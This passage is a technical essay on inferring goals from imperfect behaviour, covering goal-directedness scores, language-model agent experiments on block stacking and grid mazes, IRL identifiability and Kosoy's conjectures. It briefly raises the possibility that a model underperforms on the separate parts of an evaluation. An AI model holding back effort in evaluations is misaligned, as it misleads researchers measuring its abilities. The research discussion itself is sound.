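$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

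Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's total reward, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies that need no more ability than the agent has. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it usually fails, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

A random policy would have entered about 5 codes in the 50 steps where the person entered 40, so her GD is about (40 − 5)/(50 − 5), or 0.78. If she was too slow to enter more than 40, the denominator also becomes 40 − 5 and her GD is 1. Unlike the competence score and MEG, GD doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, because somebody who enters one code in one step also gets 1. In a hopeless task, the formula divides zero by zero, so GD is undefined.

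Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on block-stacking tasks. They estimated each model's abilities by giving it parts of the task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements that were off by about 10%. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

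On a task that involved planning and then building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD. Their failures were mostly due to limited ability. All these models are now well out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the results.

The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the separate parts. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its motivation. A low value could also mean that the model is pursuing a second goal, such as finishing quickly.

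Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by knocking down a tower and recording whether the model rebuilt it. The models that kept rebuilding were mostly those with high GD. In another test, they counted how many times a model measured a block before answering. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, which looked like persistence but probably wasn't. An observer has the same difficulty telling whether someone who keeps turning the dial is persisting or stuck.

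Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. They had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids of different sizes with different numbers of walls. Its moves were less often optimal in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which changes the layout but not the difficulty, made no significant difference. We'd expect these results from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds some grids too hard.

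The researchers also used the model's internal activity to partly reconstruct its map of where it and the goal were. This map was only approximate, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it, so some moves that looked bad may have been reasonable given the map's errors.

When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in a grid, the model reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain that pattern, and an observer would have some reason to consider "get the key" as a rival goal.

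## Why the goal stays identifiable, and when it does not

Whether an observer can recover a goal from imperfect behaviour depends mostly on whether the errors are scattered or keep favouring the same wrong target. A typist's slips produce many different wrong letters, and all they have in common is the intended word. When the language model in the grid puzzles left the best route, it mostly went towards the same useless key, which an observer could mistake for its goal.

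In each of the five cases, at least one rival goal fits what happened as well as the intended goal does, or better.

| Case | What happened | A rival goal that fits | What counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | A finger hit the wrong key | Type "definotely" | It takes as many bits to describe as it gains |
| Chess | A player overlooked a threat and lost | Lose, or win material | Her other moves, and what she does once she sees the threat |
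| Key puzzle | An agent used its only key on the wrong door | Open that door | Nothing in this maze, but perhaps its behaviour in others |
| Failed attempts | A hand slipped off a toy | Touch the toy and let go | The person pulls harder next time and stops when it comes apart |
| Lock | None of 50 codes worked | Turn the dial | Very little until the lock opens |

Typing is the simplest case because the mistakes are close to random. Two arguments explain why random mistakes leave the goal identifiable. Both apply Kosoy's published measure to a simple model of slips, but the arguments are original to this discussion, not published theorems.

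### Writing a mistake into the goal

*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits perfectly, but "pick red things" is much shorter. Suppose Alice goes on picking red things but once takes a lime by mistake. An observer could still find a goal that fits perfectly, such as "pick red things, but a lime on the ninth turn", but would have to decide whether the better fit justifies the extra length.

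In general, suppose a person makes $n$ choices, each with one right option and $m$ wrong ones, and gets $k$ of them wrong. To write these slips into the goal, the observer has to state which $k$ choices are exceptions and which wrong option the person supposedly wanted each time. This takes

$$\log_2\!\left[\binom{n}{k}\, m^k\right] \text{ bits}$$

The goal with exceptions also has a higher competence score. Suppose the baseline makes all options equally likely and each mistake costs the same amount of utility. Every sequence with $k$ or fewer mistakes then serves the intended goal at least as well as the person did, but only the person's own sequence fully serves the goal with exceptions. The score therefore rises by

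$$\log_2 \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, m^j \text{ bits}$$

The last term of this sum is the number in the first formula. The other terms add very little, because there are far more ways to make $k$ mistakes than $k-1$, so the gain in score almost exactly equals the number of bits needed to describe the exceptions. For example, if someone types 1,000 letters with 12 wrong ones, the exceptions take 146.4 bits to describe and raise the score by the same amount, to within a thousandth of a bit. The observer also needs a few more bits to say how many exceptions there are, so the rival ends up slightly behind.

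Writing only some of the slips into the goal doesn't help either. Including one of the 12 slips adds 14.6 bits to the goal's description and improves its fit to the behaviour by 11.0 bits, so that goal is 3.6 bits behind the intended one, or a twelfth as probable. There are 12 such goals, so together they are about as probable as the intended goal.

An observer can't prove from one record that the person didn't want the slips. But goals that make exceptions for the slips differ from the intended goal only on a few past occasions, so an observer who wants to predict or help the person doesn't need to choose between them.

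The argument requires the person to do clearly better than chance, since otherwise the other terms of the sum are no longer small. It also requires near misses to earn some credit. If "definitely" is a password and the observer gives no partial credit, its score is zero, as in the dead-end maze, and the goal spelled with the o leads by 39 bits.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

Random slips take a long description because the observer has to list them one by one. If the mistakes follow a short rule, the observer can describe them all by stating the rule.

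Suppose all 12 wrong letters are an s where the expected text has a z, as in "organise", and the expected text contains no other z. Stating the rule "write s for z" takes about 9 bits, and using it shortens the description of the typed text by 146 bits. The observer concludes that the person wants to write s, which is correct if the person prefers British spelling.

The calculation would be the same if the person wanted to use American spelling but was mistaken about it, like people who type "definately". The inferred rule can include mistakes the person would regret as well as preferences they would defend. Shallow search has the same effect in chess, where the goal "win material now" can explain a player's habit of taking poisoned pawns.

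### What happens on later occasions

The second argument concerns rival goals that reward a type of slip in general, such as "always type an o for the second i in 'definitely'". If slips are random, the typist meets this goal only as often as they make that particular slip.

With a substitution rate of 1.65% spread evenly over 25 wrong letters, the o appears in about one typing in 1,500. Random typing would produce it once in 26 tries, so the typist achieves this supposed goal much less often than chance. The supposed goal ties with the intended one after the single typing that contains the slip, but falls 8 bits behind after one correct typing, 16 after two, and 79 after nine.

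The rival could catch up only if the typist made this slip about as often as they typed the word correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a more general result of this kind, for an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model when the agent's mistakes follow some other pattern. If the agent has some chance of taking every action, the observer is guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the agent's best actions are also its most probable ones in every situation.

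Under this theorem, the mistakes don't need to be random. If a person made the same mistake 49% of the time and did the right thing the other 51%, the observer would still learn what they wanted. By contrast, Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes perfect play has no such guarantee under any kind of error.

The theorem describes what the observer would learn from unlimited data, and it covers only which policies are best. To learn how the agent ranks all its policies, including the bad ones, the observer needs an agent that really follows the Boltzmann model, but doesn't need to know how noisy that agent is. The theorem also requires the observer to know exactly how the environment works and how much the agent discounts the future. Skalse and Abate found the requirement about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily. They expect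 that a small error about the environment or the discount rate would usually do little harm, but they didn't prove it.

The theorem's main condition probably fails in many individual chess positions. If most beginners take a poisoned pawn, for example, their most probable move is not their best one. A Boltzmann observer who saw only such positions would conclude that beginners cared more about taking the pawn than about winning the game.

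### Temptation and false beliefs

Temptation can also make people choose the worse option most of the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. With $k = 1$, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger amount. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

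In the paper's main example, people walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice prefers the café overall and sets off along the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She gives in once she is close to the shop. Beth has similar preferences but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

The researchers then considered someone who eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other day. Counting visits would suggest that this person prefers doughnuts. A model that allows only for random noise would give the same answer, because it has to treat the detour as an accident. The paper's model also allows for temptation, and gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% also thought the person preferred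 the café.

These are close to even odds, and the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the observer has learned little about the person's goal. Most of the evidence for the café comes from the detour, since someone who liked doughnuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid them. Without the detour, the mistakes would fit the rival goal and no other behaviour would contradict it, so the observer would need other evidence, such as what the person says about doughnuts afterwards.

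False beliefs cause a similar problem. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may instead have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. If so, the observer is wrong about both the restaurant she wanted and her reason for taking that route. When the researchers asked participants to explain such routes without telling them what the walker knew, participants cited false beliefs more often than temptation.

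A person's false belief about the environment also breaks a condition of Skalse and Abate's theorem. If Beth doesn't know that the noodle shop is closed, an observer who assumes she does will interpret her choices using the wrong model of the world. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that nobody will ever have a model of human behaviour free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The practical question, then, is how large an error an observer can tolerate.

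### Several people with different blind spots

One way to separate systematic mistakes from goals is to observe several people who want the same thing but go wrong in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work even if none of the people observed is close to perfect.

Their observer doesn't need to know how people make mistakes, but does need an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each person $k$ falls short of the best possible result. It keeps every reward function $r$ that satisfies

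$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, giving less weight to later rewards. Each additional person can only rule out more reward functions. If the stated limits are correct, the true one always remains.

Kim and colleagues proved that the remaining set approaches the right one in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the people's behaviour comes close to the best policy. In the second, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one person's behaviour would be too bad under it. Nobody needs to be nearly optimal in this second situation, but their mistakes must be varied enough to rule out each of these rewards.

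They tested the second situation in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one of them. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This gap fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. For a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to assign high rewards to the places people visit most, and nearly everyone was taking the long way round.

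In a second experiment, five simulated people each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on their answers to judge between a fully correct answer and a nearly correct one. The model chose the fully correct answer 75% of the time when it had learned from all five people. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

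The main weakness is that an observer of real people rarely knows the limits $\epsilon_k$. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, while one that is too loose rules out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but say better methods are needed.

Even with correct limits, a reward that gives every action the same value remains in the set, because every action is optimal under it. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues look for the reward under which the observed people outperform some baseline policy by the largest margin. Their method is similar to the competence score and, like it, assumes that people are better than the baseline at getting what they want.

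### A player who wants to lose and fails at it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't learn a person's goal from behaviour without assumptions of this kind. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

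For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, so the policy alone can't rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so watching for longer doesn't help. They also cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues on agents that don't know which reward they should pursue. Whatever such an agent does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

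The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be. For a chess player, they would be:

- She wants nothing and plays these moves mechanically.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, and does so perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and gets it wrong every time.

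Any pair that fits has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd pair consists of that description plus a few extra instructions, so its length is close to this minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to include the strength of each of the person's biases, which can take a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

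Another rival has the opposite goal. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a player who wants to lose, and goes about it in exactly the wrong way, makes the same moves as a player who wants to win. The two explanations are about equally complex, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

#### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy replies that contrived goals score close to zero under her measure. Her result differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's because their planner and reward together have to reproduce the behaviour exactly, so the description must include every quirk and mistake. Kosoy's observer describes only the goal and asks how hard it is to serve that goal as well as the person does, so the person's quirks can stay unexplained.

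Suppose, for illustration, that the player's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the simplest program that wins as often at a normal playing speed takes 600,000, and the goals "win" and "lose" take 1,000 each.

| Explanation | Length of planner and reward together | Simplest equally good program, minus the goal's length |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to win | At least about 1,000,000 | 599,000 |
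| She wants to make exactly these moves | About 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| She wants to lose and goes about it the wrong way | About the same as the first | Below 0 |

The last row is negative because losing as often as she does is easy. A program that always plays the first legal move on a list would lose at least as often, and it can be written in far fewer than 1,000 bits. Her competence score for "lose" is also close to zero, as in the earlier chess example.

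Kosoy's measure therefore relies on the assumption that agents do better than chance at their own goals, and this excludes the player who wants to lose. The player's moves don't prove the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people must rely on shared "normative assumptions" when they judge each other's goals, and this is a good candidate for one. Kosoy has added an assumption rather than refuted their theorem. The assumption is fairly weak, since it leaves open how much better than chance people do and how they go wrong.

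The assumption can still be false. Someone new to sailing may push the tiller towards the place where they want to go, which turns the boat the other way. While this lasts, they do worse than chance, and the competence score points to the opposite destination. The measure that Everitt and colleagues used for language models can be negative in such cases, which they call "anti-goal-directedness". But that helps only an observer who already knows where the sailor wants to go. Other observers could use a prior that reflects how the sailor thinks a tiller works, or wait for the sailor to notice that the boat is turning the wrong way.

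Soto expects the penalty on complexity to favour people's real values over versions that include their biases, because the biases would take more bits to describe. The first argument above supports this for random slips. It's less convincing for a simple bias such as impatience, which takes only one number, $k$, to describe in the hyperbolic model.

### A goal of acting exactly like this brain

As mentioned earlier, a uniform baseline can favour the goal "act exactly like this brain" if a person takes enough actions.

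In chess, for example, an exact copy of a player's choices scores 4.9 bits per move when there are 30 legal moves. The goal "win" scored about 1.6 bits per move for the player who chose a top-three move 28 times out of 40. The copy therefore gains about 3.3 bits on the goal with each move, while the description of her brain stays the same length. If the relevant parts of her brain took 10 million bits to describe, the copy would overtake "win" after about 3 million moves, or 75,000 games.

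A player's recorded games are unlikely to reach that number. But her policy also covers what she would do in games that never happen, and the full competence score includes those too. Even with only two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a policy that lasts 50 steps has to specify more than a quadrillion choices, while a brain has only about a hundred trillion synapses.

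This is an extreme case of mistakes that follow a rule. A brain is a very long rule, but any rule of fixed length is short relative to the behaviour it explains if there is enough of that behaviour. The copy predicts habits, tastes and systematic errors. Truly random slips don't make it a better explanation, because even a complete description of the brain can't predict them.

A baseline that favours simple policies removes this advantage. The net score for copying the brain is then about zero, as it is for other contrived goals, no matter how much the person does.

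But the simplicity baseline also changes the scores of ordinary goals. Typing "definitely" is a very simple policy, so the baseline contains many agents that do it perfectly. Suppose the typed string is still "definotely", and the baseline weights each policy by the same code that the observer uses for goals, where a word takes 15.6 bits and an exception takes 8 more.

| Candidate goal | Net score, uniform baseline | Net score, simplicity baseline |
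|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | 23.4 | About −1 |
| "definitely", but with an o for the second i | 23.4 | About 0 |
| "playground" | −15.6 | About −16 |

With either baseline, the intended word and the version with the slip score almost the same, and both score far higher than an unrelated word. So the observer can still tell which word the typist was aiming for. But with the simplicity baseline, no goal has a clearly positive score. Ten letters aren't enough to distinguish someone who wants to write a word from a device that just prints it.

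This seems reasonable for ten letters, but a richer policy should give better evidence of the goal. A person who wants to write "definitely" will also fix typos and find the right keys on an unfamiliar keyboard, while a simple printing device won't. In chess, the observer also has to include computing time when measuring a program's complexity, or a program that searches every possible game will count as simple.

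### How much of the goal is left open

Even a perfect agent's behaviour doesn't reveal every detail of its utility function. Some of the missing details are harmless. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a bonus for entering a certain room and pays the same amount when it leaves. The two cancel out, so its best route stays the same. Such changes are called potential shaping. They have the form

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

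where the agent takes action $a$ and moves from situation $s$ to $s'$, $\gamma$ is its discount factor, and $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data on an expert's behaviour can remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a noisy agent's behaviour in a fixed environment determines its reward except for potential shaping and the rewards for situations that never occur. Both exceptions are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to lead to the right actions if the rules change.

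In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy tried to state a similar result for her own theory. She considered an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly under the Solomonoff prior. She conjectured that if the same policy is perfect in this sense for two computable utility functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$, the functions must be locally equivalent, meaning that near any possible history, $U_1 = \alpha U_2 + \beta$ for some positive number $\alpha$ and some number $\beta$. The two functions would then describe the same preferences among similar histories.

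The conjecture is false as stated. Kosoy accepted a counterexample that uses an action the agent never takes. Setting the utility of everything that follows that action to zero does not change the agent's behaviour. For example, if a chess player never resigns on the first move, we cannot learn from her play how she would rank the ways of spending the afternoon after resigning.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

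- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does.
- Use a special class of reward functions, which she calls instrumental.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the agent's own policy can produce.
- Require the agent to act perfectly even after histories that its own policy would never produce.

She noted that the third might be too weak for an assistant meant to do better than the person, since the assistant would have to judge actions the person never takes. It's unclear how to extend the fourth to imperfect agents.

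Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. Suppose an agent wants the longest possible unbroken run of some good observation, starting from the first step. Its utility for a run of length $k$ could be $1-2^{-k}$ or $1-3^{-k}$. If one action always gives the best chance of continuing the run, always taking it is the best policy for both functions. But the functions imply different attitudes to risk, because only an agent with the first would give up a certain run of length one for a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of none. If the agent never faces such a gamble, we can't tell from its behaviour which function it has. This policy is very simple, so the counterexample might not apply to highly capable agents, though the commenter suspected that similar counterexamples would.

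Kosoy had earlier made a weaker conjecture about policies that have very high goal-directed intelligence for two different combinations of utility function and prior. She conjectured that a perfect agent for one combination would do almost as well as possible by the standards of the other. If so, an observer could infer the wrong goal, and an agent that pursued it perfectly would still serve the person almost as well as possible. She later said that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might be true. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly aims only for a reward that makes a boundedly rational player respond in roughly the same way as the true reward would. It finds that even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

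If the observer doesn't know the prior either, different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. Someone who carries an umbrella may think that rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Kosoy suggests recovering only the product of probability and utility, since this product determines the choice.

#### People who leave room for improvement

The failed conjectures concern perfect or nearly perfect agents, while the agents in the five cases are far from perfect. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to become more stable as an agent's score increases. At the other extreme, she says there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock.

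In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that an observer can presumably infer an agent's utility function exactly only in the limit where the agent is perfect, and a perfect agent needs no help. An imperfect agent has room to improve, but errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more competently.

She suggests giving the assistant an advantage over the person. It could have more actions or observations, but she finds this somewhat disappointing, because the assistant should also be better at thinking. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, or the ability to run computations that the person can't.

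An assistant can help a chess player or a typist despite small errors in the goal it has inferred. If it has inferred from a beginner's games that she wants to win, it can show her that her queen is in danger without knowing exactly how much she values a draw. Small errors matter more when the assistant pursues the goal much further than the person could, into situations where her behaviour provides no evidence of what she wants.
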